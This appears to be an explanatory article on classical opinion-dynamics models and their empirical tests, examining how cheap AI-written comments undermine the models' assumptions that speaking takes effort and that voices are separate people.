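# How cheap AI-generated discourse affects collective opinion

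## Opinion-dynamics models and what they assume about speakers

Researchers in opinion dynamics study what a population comes to believe, mainly by using models, which are sets of rules for how each person's opinion changes after hearing others. Psychologists and mathematicians wrote the first such models in the 1950s, drawing on experiments about conformity in groups, and researchers from physics to political science have since applied them to elections, surveys and social media. In nearly all of this work the speakers are people. That is no longer a safe assumption online, because large language models (AI systems that produce text) can write a plausible comment on almost any subject at almost no cost.

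Suppose a thread about a plan to close a city centre to cars has several hundred replies, for and against, and AI wrote most of them. The accounts have ordinary names, and the replies mention school runs, deliveries and asthma. A synthetic voice is an account or speaker whose words AI writes and which readers may take for a person. Two-sided synthetic discourse occurs when such voices argue for both sides of a question, whether one operator runs all the accounts or each side runs its own.

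Reading this thread could shift people's average opinion of the plan. It could also leave the average unchanged while opinions spread out, with supporters growing keener and opponents more hostile. Readers could keep their opinions but come to dislike the other camp or misjudge its size. Those who suspect that many of the replies are artificial could also lose trust in the genuine ones. Each outcome needs its own measure, because a thread may change one without changing the others.

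### Measuring agreement and division

Opinion-dynamics models represent opinions as numbers. The simplest scale has two values, as in a referendum. Surveys often use longer scales. For example, the European Social Survey asks respondents to place themselves between 0 (European unification has already gone too far) and 10 (it should go further). Most models with graded opinions use a range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

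*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) defines consensus strictly as a state in which everyone holds the same opinion. Real societies never reach that state, so in practice the word means that opinions have become nearly the same, and researchers judge how near by the standard deviation or another measure of spread. The choice of measure can change which of two populations counts as closer to consensus. Suppose one population is 85% against a proposal and 15% in favour, and another is 10% against, 80% neutral and 10% in favour. The first has the larger majority, but the second has the smaller spread (a standard deviation of 0.45 versus 0.71, if the three answers count as −1, 0 and 1).

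Polarization is a state in which opinions gather in separate camps. Scholars agree that the extreme case is half the population at each end of the scale, but they agree much less about the cases in between. If the standard deviation is rescaled so that the extreme case scores 1, a population spread evenly across the scale scores about 0.58. A population split into two tight camps at 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores only 0.4, although most observers would call it the more divided of the two. For this reason, some researchers look at whether the distribution has two peaks, and others measure the gap between groups identified in advance, such as the voters of two parties. Psychologists use the term "group polarization" differently, to mean that a group moves together towards a more extreme view, even if it ends in perfect consensus.

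Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with them. It is based on political or social identity, and questionnaires usually measure it by asking how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one. None of the four models below has a variable for it. They output only opinions, so if a thread made the two camps despise each other without changing anyone's view of the car ban, these models would show no effect.

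### Averaging: the DeGroot model

The social psychologist John French proposed the oldest of the four models in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974. French wanted to measure social power within a group, while DeGroot had in mind a panel of experts who need to combine their differing probability estimates into one.

Everyone starts with an opinion. In each round, every person hears the current opinions of the others and adopts a weighted average of those opinions and their own. If $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of person $i$ in round $t$, the rule is

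$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the influence weight, the share of person $i$'s updated opinion that comes from speaker $j$. No weight is negative, and each person's weights, including the one on their own opinion, add up to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe the weights as a finite resource that each person divides up. More for one speaker means less for somebody else.

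Equivalently, each speaker moves the listener by the speaker's weight times the gap between their opinions. With a weight of 0.25, a speaker whose opinion is one point away moves the listener by 0.25 points, and one whose opinion is a tenth of a point away moves the listener by 0.025 points. Speakers therefore have more effect the more they disagree with the listener, a feature that other modelers later dropped.

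A three-person example shows how the process works. A gives weight 0.5 to its own opinion and 0.5 to B's. B gives 0.25 to A's, 0.5 to its own and 0.25 to C's. C gives 0.5 to B's and 0.5 to its own, so A and C never hear each other directly. A starts with an opinion of 1, fully in favour of a proposal, and B and C start at 0.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
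| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.28125 | 0.25 | 0.21875 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first round, A averages its own opinion of 1 with B's 0 and moves to 0.5. B gives A's opinion a weight of one quarter and moves to 0.25, since the other opinions it counts are 0. C hears only B and itself, both at 0, so it stays at 0 until the second round, when A's view reaches it through B. From then on, A and C halve their distance from 0.25 in every round.

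The end point follows from the weights. Each person has a long-run influence, which is the share of that person's starting opinion in the final common one. Writing these shares as $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, a person's share is the sum, over everyone who listens to that person, of the listener's own share times the weight the listener gives:

$$p_A = 0.5\,p_A + 0.25\,p_B$$
$$p_B = 0.5\,p_A + 0.5\,p_B + 0.5\,p_C$$
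$$p_C = 0.25\,p_B + 0.5\,p_C$$

Since the three shares must add up to 1, they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The final opinion is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25, so the average has fallen from 0.33 although nobody brought in a new argument. If B had been the only supporter, all three would have ended at 0.5, because B counts double when both of the others listen to B. In a nearly identical example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, the middle person listens more to the others, dividing attention equally at a third each, and loses influence as a result, with shares of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

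In these averaging models, the group typically converges to a single opinion. If everyone gives at least some weight to their own view, the group reaches consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through others. Without the condition on self-weight, two people could each adopt the other's opinion completely and swap views forever. The sizes of the positive weights affect which opinion the group settles on and how fast, but not whether it agrees. No one's opinion can leave the range in which the group began, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged.

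### Averaging with an innate opinion: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

Universal agreement is a strange thing to predict about public life. Robert Abelson, who worked on models of this family in the 1960s, wondered in print "what on earth one must assume" to get a community split into two camps. The sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave a partial answer in the 1990s. In their model each person has an innate opinion, a starting view to which that person keeps returning (their own literature calls it a prejudice). The rule is

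$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the innate opinion and $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence. With $\lambda_i = 1$ for everyone, this is DeGroot's rule. With $\lambda_i = 0$ the person ignores all others.

If A, B and C keep the same weights as before and each has a susceptibility of 0.5, each person's new opinion in every round is half the weighted group average and half the opinion they started with. After one round A is at 0.75, B at 0.125 and C at 0. The opinions eventually settle at about 0.71, 0.13 and 0.04, so the distance between A and C falls from 1 to two thirds and shrinks no further. Since only A had an innate opinion other than 0, these values are also the share of A's innate opinion in each person's final opinion, which is an eighth for B and a twenty-fourth for C.

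In the long run, then, everyone's opinion is a fixed mixture of innate opinions, provided that each person either has some attachment to an innate opinion or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who does. The mixture differs from person to person, so disagreement lasts even in a group where everybody hears everybody else. In matrix form the end state is $x^* = (I-\Lambda W)^{-1}(I-\Lambda)u$, where $W$ holds the weights, $\Lambda$ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix.

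The innate opinion can be interpreted in more than one way. Friedkin and Johnsen usually set it equal to the person's first opinion in the discussion, which reflects whatever shaped that person beforehand. Proskurnikov and Tempo allow it to be something else, such as a view that a newspaper or broadcaster keeps supplying. They also point out that researchers have checked this model against experiments in small and medium-sized groups, which is more testing than most competing models have had.

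### Bounded confidence

Another answer to Abelson's puzzle is that people stop listening to those who disagree with them too much. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that Guillaume Deffuant and his co-workers, and the pair Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, arrived at this idea independently around 2000. In both versions, people are influenced only by those whose opinions differ from their own by no more than a threshold $\varepsilon$.

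Deffuant's version proceeds by meetings of two. In each step two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves towards the other by a fraction $\mu$ of the gap, where $\mu$ is at most one half:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu\,[x_j(t) - x_i(t)]$$

with the mirror image for person $j$. At $\mu = 0.5$ they meet in the middle.

In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) have everyone update their opinion at the same time. Each person adopts the plain average of all opinions within $\varepsilon$ of their own, including their own. Take five people at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, with a threshold of 0.25. The person at 0 averages with the one at 0.2 and moves to 0.1. The person at 0.2 averages with both neighbours and stays. The person at 0.4 is too far from the one at 0.8 to count their opinion, and moves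 down to 0.3. The people at 0.8 and 1 both move to 0.9. In the next round the lower three are all within 0.25 of one another and settle on 0.2. Nobody moves after that, so two groups remain, with three people at 0.2 and two at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.45, the same five people reach consensus at about 0.46 in four rounds, because the person in the middle now averages opinions from both sides and draws them together.

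Larger populations behave similarly. They converge when the threshold is wide and split into clusters that no longer affect each other when it is narrow. Narrower thresholds produce more clusters. Starnini and colleagues give the thresholds needed for consensus in very large populations whose opinions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. In Deffuant's version, complete consensus needs a threshold above 0.5. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, about 0.2 is enough if people hear a great many others, but the threshold rises to 0.5 if the number of contacts stays limited. A slightly wider threshold does not always bring more agreement in the Hegselmann-Krause version.

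Thresholds can differ between people, and the outcome can then be far from a compromise. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which people near the two ends of the scale have very narrow thresholds and moderates have wide ones. Even when opinions start out perfectly symmetrical, nearly the whole population can end up at one extreme, because the extremists influence the moderates but are hardly influenced by them.

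### The voter model

The voter model is the simplest of the four and the one physicists have studied most. Each person holds one of two opinions, such as yes or no. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. If $m$ of a person's $k$ neighbours disagree with them, that person switches with probability $m/k$ when chosen.

In any finite, connected population, this copying ends in consensus, since once everybody agrees there is no other opinion left to copy. Where everyone can meet everyone, an opinion's chance of taking over equals its share at the start, so a view held by 30% of people has a 30% chance. Where some people have many more contacts than others, their opinions count for more because others copy them more often. When everyone can meet everyone, the time to consensus grows in proportion to the size of the population, so for a whole country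 the mixed state along the way matters more than the final consensus.

Suppose the three people in the DeGroot example each copy one opinion at random instead of averaging, with the old influence weights as the probabilities (copying oneself means no change). All three then end up at A's yes with probability 0.25 and at no otherwise, whereas under DeGroot's rule everyone ends up a quarter of the way towards yes. The expected average opinion is the same in both cases, so a study that recorded only averages over many runs could not distinguish the two rules.

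Modelers have extended this basic rule. One extension adds noise, a small probability that a person changes opinion for private reasons. In simulations with 500 people, when such changes are very rare, the population stays near one consensus for a long time and then flips to the other, while at a higher rate it stays split about evenly between the two opinions. In another extension, the q-voter model, a person adopts the opinion of a sample of $q$ neighbours when all of them agree, instead of copying a single neighbour. The model was inspired by Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a unanimous group swayed people far more than a group with even one dissenter.

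### Moving away from a speaker

Under all four rules, a listener moves closer to a speaker, copies them, or ignores them, but never moves away. Other models allow listeners to move away. In models with distancing, a listener who hears a view too far from their own shifts in the opposite direction, so a population that starts in moderate disagreement can end up in two camps at opposite extremes. In models with directional updating, a message in favour makes any listener more favourable and a message against makes any listener less so, whatever they thought before. Mild supporters who talk among themselves can therefore become strong supporters, which averaging can never produce.

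These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from a single observation. If an opponent of the car ban reads a reply in favour and softens a little, both averaging and directional updating can explain the change. If a firm opponent reads a lukewarm reply against the ban and becomes firmer, the change fits distancing, because the reader would have recoiled from a view that seemed too weak, but it also fits directional updating, because the reply was against the ban. An experimenter has to vary both the reader's starting point and the message's position to find out which mechanism is at work.

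### Six assumptions about speakers

The four models, or the usual ways of reading them, rest on six assumptions about the people who speak. Some are part of the formulas, and people add others when they apply the formulas to real conversations.

1. Speaking takes effort, so volume tells us something. None of the rules contains a cost of speaking. The assumption enters when a reader, or a researcher, takes three hundred replies as a sign that a large number of people cared enough to write. Volume also turns into influence inside the models. In the voter model a person is twice as likely to copy a view that six neighbours hold as one that three hold. In averaging models, as Flache and colleagues note, the influence weights can stand for how often two people interact, and on that reading someone who posts more weighs more.

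2. Every speaker can also be influenced. In Deffuant's rule the two parties to a meeting move by equal amounts. Flache and colleagues make two-way influence a condition for including a model in their review, and leave out models of contagion, in which a sick person can infect a healthy one but the healthy one cannot pass on health. DeGroot's formula does allow a person to put all their weight on their own opinion. Its usual interpretation, however, is a group whose members all give some ground, as A, B and C do on their way to 0.25.

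3. Fixed speakers are few. A fixed speaker influences others and never changes; the literature also says stubborn agent, zealot or committed agent. Modelers have mostly used such speakers to represent charismatic leaders or media outlets, a handful of special cases in a population that otherwise listens. The formulas themselves set no upper limit on their number.

4. Voices are separate sources. The Hegselmann-Krause rule counts heads: everyone within the threshold enters the average once, so a hundred accounts with one operator behind them enter it a hundred times. The q-voter model treats $q$ neighbours who agree as $q$ people who each made up their mind. Separateness matters even more when economists use DeGroot's rule as a model of learning. There each person starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of some true value, and a growing society closes in on the truth only if the influence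 of its most influential member shrinks towards nothing.

5. The words people post are their own. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, split every model into three parts: a rule for who hears whom, a rule that turns a speaker's attitude into a message, and a rule by which the listener updates. In the DeGroot and Hegselmann-Krause models the part in the middle does nothing, and the message simply equals the attitude. Some newer models do separate private from expressed opinions, since people soften what they say under pressure to conform or exaggerate it as a bargaining move. Even there the distortion comes from the speaker. Software that drafts or rewrites a person's post would need a term of its own.

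6. Influence weights do not depend on doubts about who is real. Flache and colleagues call fixed weights the defining feature of the classical averaging models, and they list persuasiveness, social status, frequency of interaction and power as things that the weights may represent. Whether the speaker exists is not on the list. Under bounded confidence the weights do change, but only with the distance between opinions, and in the voter model every neighbour is equally worth copying. A reader of the car-ban thread who becomes suspicious would presumably give less weight to accounts that look artificial. Because each person's weights must add up to 1, the weight that such a reader withdraws has to go somewhere, to other speakers or to the reader's own opinion, and none of the four rules specifies which.

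## How well the models predict real opinion change

Researchers can test an opinion-dynamics model on individuals or on populations. For individuals, they show participants someone else's opinion and check whether the participants change their own as the model predicts. For populations, they compare the model's forecast with surveys from different years. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because a population's opinions also depend on who talks to whom, the news and many other factors that laboratory experiments leave out. In the experiments most relevant to these models, participants respond to other people or to texts that researchers wrote, rather than to AI.

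### Shifts towards another person's opinion

Several models of polarization assume that people move away from their opponents' views (distancing), but the evidence for this was long ambiguous. In some older experiments, participants heard an opposing group's views together with more extreme views from their own side, so those who moved away from their opponents could equally have been moving towards their allies.

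Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) avoided this problem in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* by showing each participant the opinion of one anonymous person at a time. In their first experiment, at the University of Groningen, 89 sociology students rated 31 issues from 0 to 100. On seven to nine issues they then saw another person's rating and gave their own again, for a total of 617 exchanges. On average, participants moved towards the other person, and they moved further when the disagreement was larger. A straight line described the relation well, as DeGroot's rule predicts, and curves that allow for repulsion did not fit significantly better. Participants who already agreed perfectly with the other person moved away by about four points, but for them any change counts as a move away.

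The second experiment tested whether disliking a partner changes how people respond to that partner's opinion. A hundred students from all faculties interacted in real time with partners in the same laboratory, usually nine times each. In about half of the 850 interactions, the researchers tried to make participants dislike their partner by revealing that the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other) or had chosen to send them an insulting message. In these interactions, participants moved towards their partner's opinion in 33% of cases, stayed put in 58% and moved away in 9%. In the other interactions, the figures were 35%, 58% and 7%.

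The manipulation lowered the average liking score only from about 60 to 57 on a 0 to 100 scale, so most participants still felt neutral or slightly warm towards their partner. Average shifts were also positive among those who gave their partner low scores, but the experiment cannot rule out repulsion between people who see each other as political enemies. Takács and colleagues acknowledge that participants could assume their partners were fellow students, and that they deliberately left group identity out of the design.

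In the same data, people were most likely to keep their answer when their opinion was closest to their partner's. About 75% of answers stayed the same in the nearest quarter of cases and about 51% in the rest, with no difference between medium and large distances. Bounded confidence predicts that those furthest from their partner would be the most likely to keep their answer, because it assumes people ignore opinions beyond some distance from their own.

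The evidence above concerns one speaker at a time, but a person in DeGroot's model averages the opinions of several. In the workshop talk *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, Mäs reported an online experiment in which opinions moved linearly towards the average of other people's opinions. He predicted from this that social influence should reduce polarization, and a second experiment and large-scale field data supported the prediction. The abstract gives no sample sizes, so the result is best read as support for the Groningen findings.

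### Very large disagreements

Student samples may contain too few strong opponents for repulsion to appear, so Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands with an interest in politics. Participants gave their opinion on development aid and on tax deals between the government and multinational companies, read a post of 100 to 200 words for or against each policy, and gave their opinion again.

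The three researchers fitted a rule that can produce averaging, weakened averaging or repulsion, depending on the data. If $d$ is the distance between the reader's opinion and the position of the post, as a fraction of the whole scale, the shift towards the post is

$$\Delta = \alpha d - \beta d^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the pull of the argument and $\beta$ is the rate at which disagreement weakens that pull. With $\beta = 0$ this is plain averaging. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the shift turns negative at a distance of $\alpha/\beta$, and readers beyond that point move away. The estimates were about 0.21 for $\alpha$ and 0.26 for $\beta$, which puts the turning point at roughly 80% of the scale. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Keijzer and colleagues call the evidence for repulsion weak.

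The two teams' fitted curves imply the following average shifts, in points on a 100-point scale. Positive numbers are shifts towards the other opinion.

| Distance between opinions | Takács and colleagues, first experiment | Keijzer and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 80 | 17 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | −5 |

One study showed people a bare number and the other showed them an argument, so the sizes of the shifts need not match. Both curves show movement towards the other opinion at moderate distances, but they diverge at large ones. The last entry is partly hypothetical because a reader at a distance of 100 is already at one end of the scale and cannot record a move further away. The statistical model therefore treats the ends of the scale as cut-off points on a longer one.

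The wording of posts also affected how readers' opinions changed. Some posts used words about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others used words about loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. In the fitted model, strongly right-wing readers of a harm-and-fairness post move away from it even if they nearly agreed with it beforehand. Repulsion may therefore depend as much on the political camp a text seems to come from as on the position it takes. When 62 participants answered again a week later, wording no longer improved the model's predictions, but the general shift towards the posts had not faded.

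A second study, with 272 people, gave a less encouraging result. Participants read short statements by participants in the first study, but about a third of them answered one of the two questions twice without reading anything in between. Opinions changed no more among those who had read a statement than among those who had not. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and this noise can look like influence. Someone whose first answer was unusually extreme tends to give a more ordinary one the second time, and so moves closer to most other people. The Groningen experiments can't measure this effect because everyone in them saw an opinion. It was probably not the main cause of opinion change there, since participants in the second experiment repeated their first answer exactly in 58% of cases.

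Outside the laboratory, the evidence on repulsion is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe a field experiment by Christopher Bail and co-workers in which conservative Twitter users became more conservative after a bot showed them posts from the other side. They judge such backfire effects to be far from universal and hard to predict. They also describe a study in which Hobolt and co-workers arranged video discussions about immigration policy in the UK. Participants who talked with like-minded people became more extreme in their opinions and disliked the other side more, while dislike fell in politically mixed groups. Averaging cannot explain the shift to more extreme opinions, because it never takes a group beyond its starting range.

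### Confidence and changing influence weights

The models with fixed weights do not account for how confident a speaker sounds. *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of confidence by asking 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants answered each question with a number and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could revise their own.

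People kept their answer in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other person's answer in 4%. Those who compromised moved 40% of the way to the other person's answer on average. If keeping counts as a weight of 0 and adopting as a weight of 1, the other person's average influence weight is about 0.21. A model that moves every listener a fifth of the way can therefore predict the average correctly but be wrong about nearly every individual, since most people either did not move or moved a good deal further.

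Participants who were more confident than the other person mostly kept their answer, and those who were equally or less confident mostly compromised, unless the two answers were already close. When the other estimate was within 30% of their own, participants usually kept their answer and often became more confident in it. Influence was strongest at intermediate distances and weakened when the other estimate differed by more than about 110%. This differs from the Groningen results, possibly because the questions had correct answers, and people are more likely to dismiss a very different number as a mistake than a distant political opinion.

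Participants responded to confidence even though it was a poor guide to accuracy. Across all answers, the correlation between the two was close to zero, and only the highest confidence rating was a reasonably good sign that an answer was right.

Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated what would happen if 52 people with the opinions and confidence levels from an earlier session met in random pairs 300 times. Most of them ended up with similar opinions, but the opinion they settled on had almost no relation to the average at the start. It depended on whether a cluster of unsure people happened to agree early on, or whether one or a few very confident people pulled the others towards them. The researchers did not observe this result in a real group.

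*Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) used an online game to test the Martins model, which is related to the bounded confidence model but has a main parameter that is easier for experimenters to control than a confidence threshold. The model made reasonable predictions when two players' opinions were close. When their opinions were far apart, players behaved more as if they were choosing between separate options than adjusting a position on a scale.

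The most direct tests of the Friedkin-Johnsen model come from small-group discussions. In *Assessing the Model*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) recorded people's attitudes before and after discussions in groups of two, three and four, and asked them how much weight they had given to themselves and to each of the others. The researchers used these reports as the model's influence weights, so they could predict each person's final attitude without first fitting the model to the outcome. They compared the model's accuracy with that of a simpler forecast in which everyone ends up at the average of the group's initial attitudes. They also fitted each person's susceptibility to the data and compared it with the weight the person reported giving to their own view.

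Later work with the same model suggests that the weights do not stay fixed. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, had 30 small groups discuss 15 dilemmas in a row. Each dilemma asked how sure of success one should be before choosing a risky, high-payoff option over a safer, low-payoff one. Their theory holds that people who strongly influenced the group on earlier issues become more attached to their own view on later ones, while people with little influence become more open to others. The groups' behavior fit this prediction, and the effect grew over the sequence. In simulations of the theory, one member typically ends up with almost all the influence. Participants in the study by Takács and colleagues moved much less in response to a partner's second message than to the first, which is another reason to doubt fixed weights.

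### Exchanging arguments

In real discussions people usually give reasons. Argument-based models represent this by treating a person's opinion as the balance of the arguments they currently accept for and against a position. People pass arguments to each other in conversation, and their opinions change as a result. Some versions also include biased processing, people's tendency to accept an argument more readily when it fits their existing opinion.

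*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) tested such a model with data from 1,078 people in Germany. Participants rated six ways of generating electricity, from coal to offshore wind, on a nine-point scale. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the technologies and rated it again. For all six technologies, the model predicted individual changes better with moderate biased processing than with none.

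Banisch and Shamon next tested whether the model could reproduce the spread of opinions in the whole sample. Simulated people exchanged arguments and also received random ones from an outside source, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the bias and the share of outside arguments to fit the survey. The fit was nearly perfect in all six cases and again required moderate bias. This consistency is encouraging because the two estimates of the bias rest on different data. But the model had two adjustable parameters for each technology and had to match only one snapshot of opinion. The researchers say that other models might fit equally well and that they have no data on how opinions changed over time.

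In the simulations, a steady supply of balanced arguments made polarization more likely under some settings, because people with biased processing pick out the arguments that suit them from an even mixture.

### The European Social Survey test

Forecasting how opinions will change is harder than matching a snapshot of them. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) evaluated four models on forecasting. Two were bounded-confidence models, one by Deffuant and one by Hegselmann and Krause. Carpentras and co-workers had earlier derived the third from experimental data. The fourth, by Peter Duggins, includes intolerance, susceptibility and conformity, with traits that vary from person to person.

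The researchers give each model the distribution of answers from one survey round, and the model predicts the distribution for the next round. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For example, if a prediction put one respondent in ten at 5 instead of 6 and was otherwise correct, the distance would be 0.1 points. A search algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total error over the early rounds. The researchers then use the calibrated model to predict later rounds.

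An error figure alone does not reveal whether a model is any good. Moor-Smith and Carpentras therefore compare each model with the no-change baseline, the forecast that the next round will look exactly like the last one. Their score, the explained variance, is

$$V = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{no change}}}$$

where each $E$ is the total error of a forecast. A perfect model scores 1. If the baseline's total error is 0.4 and the model's is 0.3, the score is 0.25. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

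Before using real data, the researchers tested whether the method could identify a correct model. They had each model generate 100 artificial histories of 1,000 people over ten rounds, then calibrated the same model on the first half of each history and tried to recover its behaviour. When opinions had changed enough, the calibrated model predicted about as well as the model that had generated the data. When opinions had barely changed, the baseline beat even the true model. If only one pair of people influenced each other between two rounds, for example, the baseline gets only that pair wrong, while the true model, which picks pairs at random, will probably miss that pair and also move two people whose opinions did not change. The Duggins model has so much randomness that in 72% of cases it did worse than the baseline on data it had generated.

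The real data came from the European Social Survey, whose eleven rounds run from 2002 to 2024. The researchers looked for questions whose answers had changed a good deal and chose six:

- trust in other people, in Hungary
- happiness, in Portugal
- religious belief, in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration, in the UK
- trust in the United Nations, in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy, in Finland

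Scores clustered around zero for every model on every question, and no model consistently beat the baseline. In most cases the parameter search settled on values that stop opinions from changing, such as a confidence threshold near zero or almost no meetings between people. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this "freezing", and a frozen model makes the same predictions as the baseline.

### Reasons for the failure

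It is hard to blame the method alone for the models' poor predictions. Judging by the tests on artificial histories, calibration should have found the right behaviour if one of the two bounded-confidence models had generated the data, with a similar amount of change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions do not follow the dynamics of the four models. They add that their score penalises models with a large random component, and that the result does not extend to all opinion-dynamics models. The four did not include DeGroot's model, the Friedkin-Johnsen model or the voter model.

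The result is weaker evidence about whether people influence one another. The survey is cross-sectional, meaning that it questions a new sample of people in each round. If equal numbers of people move from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 3, the distribution stays the same and the Wasserstein distance is zero. Starnini and colleagues note that surveys that follow the same people find frequent individual changes, while national distributions stay very stable from year to year. People could therefore be influencing one another constantly even when no change is the best forecast for the distribution. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, once a population reaches the end state, opinions stay where they are for as long as innate opinions do, so the model would only tie with the baseline even if it described influence correctly.

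The amount of change was also small, even in the six cases chosen for having a lot of it. To qualify, a question needed a total drift of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten steps between rounds. That averages 0.03 per step, or about a third of a point every two years on the survey's usual scale from 0 to 10. Some of this change must come from differences between successive samples, and some from events such as a recession or a change of government, which can alter satisfaction with democracy without any conversation between citizens. The four models have no variable for events.

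The survey also does not record who talks to whom. Surveys that follow the same people over time usually do not either, so researchers cannot tell whether a model failed because its rule for how opinions change was wrong or because it put the wrong people in contact.

Some models have reproduced real population-level patterns. According to Starnini and colleagues, a version of the voter model matched the distribution of vote shares across US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Matching a distribution is a weaker achievement than forecasting, because many different processes can produce the same one.

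### Conditions and magnitudes

A model that cannot forecast can still help researchers find out which conditions change an outcome. Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 people who heard only from those with the most similar opinions, and varied how many people each one heard from and how much disagreement it took to repel a listener. When repulsion required a very large disagreement, letting people hear from almost everyone led to consensus. When a smaller disagreement was enough, the same wide exposure split the population into two extreme camps. The simulation could not show which case is closer to reality, but it showed that the repulsion threshold was the quantity to measure. Keijzer and colleagues then ran the simulation 10,000 times with the estimates from their first Facebook study, and found that wider exposure reduced polarization.

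That answer also depends on opinions starting out evenly spread and everyone being equally likely to speak. Keijzer and colleagues point out that people with strong views speak up more often, and that extreme views are the most likely to repel. Cheap AI text directly changes how likely people are to speak, because anyone who uses it can speak as often as they like.

Predictions about the size of a change are much less secure. Suppose a modeler assumes that synthetic voices supply a tenth of the influence on everyone, and calculates that average support for the car ban will rise by five points in a year. The calculation depends on an influence weight, and the experiments suggest anything from almost nothing, in the second Facebook study, to about a fifth of the gap, for large disagreements in the first Groningen experiment. It also assumes that this weight holds over thousands of encounters,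 although the Groningen students moved much less the second time, and that nothing else moves opinion in the meantime. Some researchers now replace the simulated people with language models, which makes the conversations more lifelike but does not supply these measurements. The modeler may well be right that support would rise, and about which conditions would make it rise faster, but there is no comparable evidence for the figure of five points.

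## From cheap production to actual exposure

The assumption that speaking takes effort is the easiest of the six to test, because effort can be measured in money. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. A 50-word comment takes about 70 tokens, so a million comments take 70 million. Prices run from under a dollar per million output tokens for small models to $25 or more for the strongest ones. The million comments would therefore cost $70 at $1 per million tokens and $1,750 at $25. A person who spent two minutes on each would need about 33,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work, which would cost $400,000 in wages at $12 an hour.

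Replies that fit a conversation cost more, because the model has to read the conversation first. If it reads 500 tokens before each reply, and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the bill rises to $170 for the cheap model and $4,250 for the expensive one. Operators can also run a model on their own machines and pay no developer. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small downloadable models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has tested those models in a real campaign.

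An operator also needs accounts to post from, and these can cost more than the text. If an account costs 25 cents to set up and the platform removes it after 50 comments, accounts add half a cent to each comment, or $5,000 per million comments. That is more than it costs to generate the text with the strongest model. If the platform removes the account after five comments, accounts cost $50,000 per million comments. Platforms have some control over the price of an account, though they cannot make text expensive again.

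### Effort as a signal

Economists call an action a costly signal when it is informative because people without the relevant quality would not find it worth doing. A handwritten letter to a council about a car ban shows the writer's opinion and also that the writer cared enough to spend half an hour on it, which most people with only a mild preference would not do. Three hundred letters show that at least three hundred people cared that much.

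The signal is reliable as long as faking it costs more than the expected gain. If one comment costs $c$, imitating $N$ commenters costs $Nc$. At two minutes of paid work each, 100,000 fake comments cost $40,000. With the cheap model they cost $17, plus the cost of the accounts. A large company facing a ban on one of its products could have afforded the $40,000, so the signal was never very reliable where rich organisations had a stake. The fall in price matters more for everyone else, since a single enthusiast on either side can now produce a volume of comments that once required substantial funding.

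The 300 replies in the car-ban thread are evidence that many residents care about the plan only to the extent that so many replies would be more likely if many cared than if few did. When residents typed every reply, the thread took them about ten hours in total, so it was much more likely in a town that cared. The same thread now costs about five cents to write, and one person could produce it in a town where hardly anyone has an opinion. A reader can therefore infer very little from the number of replies about how many people care.

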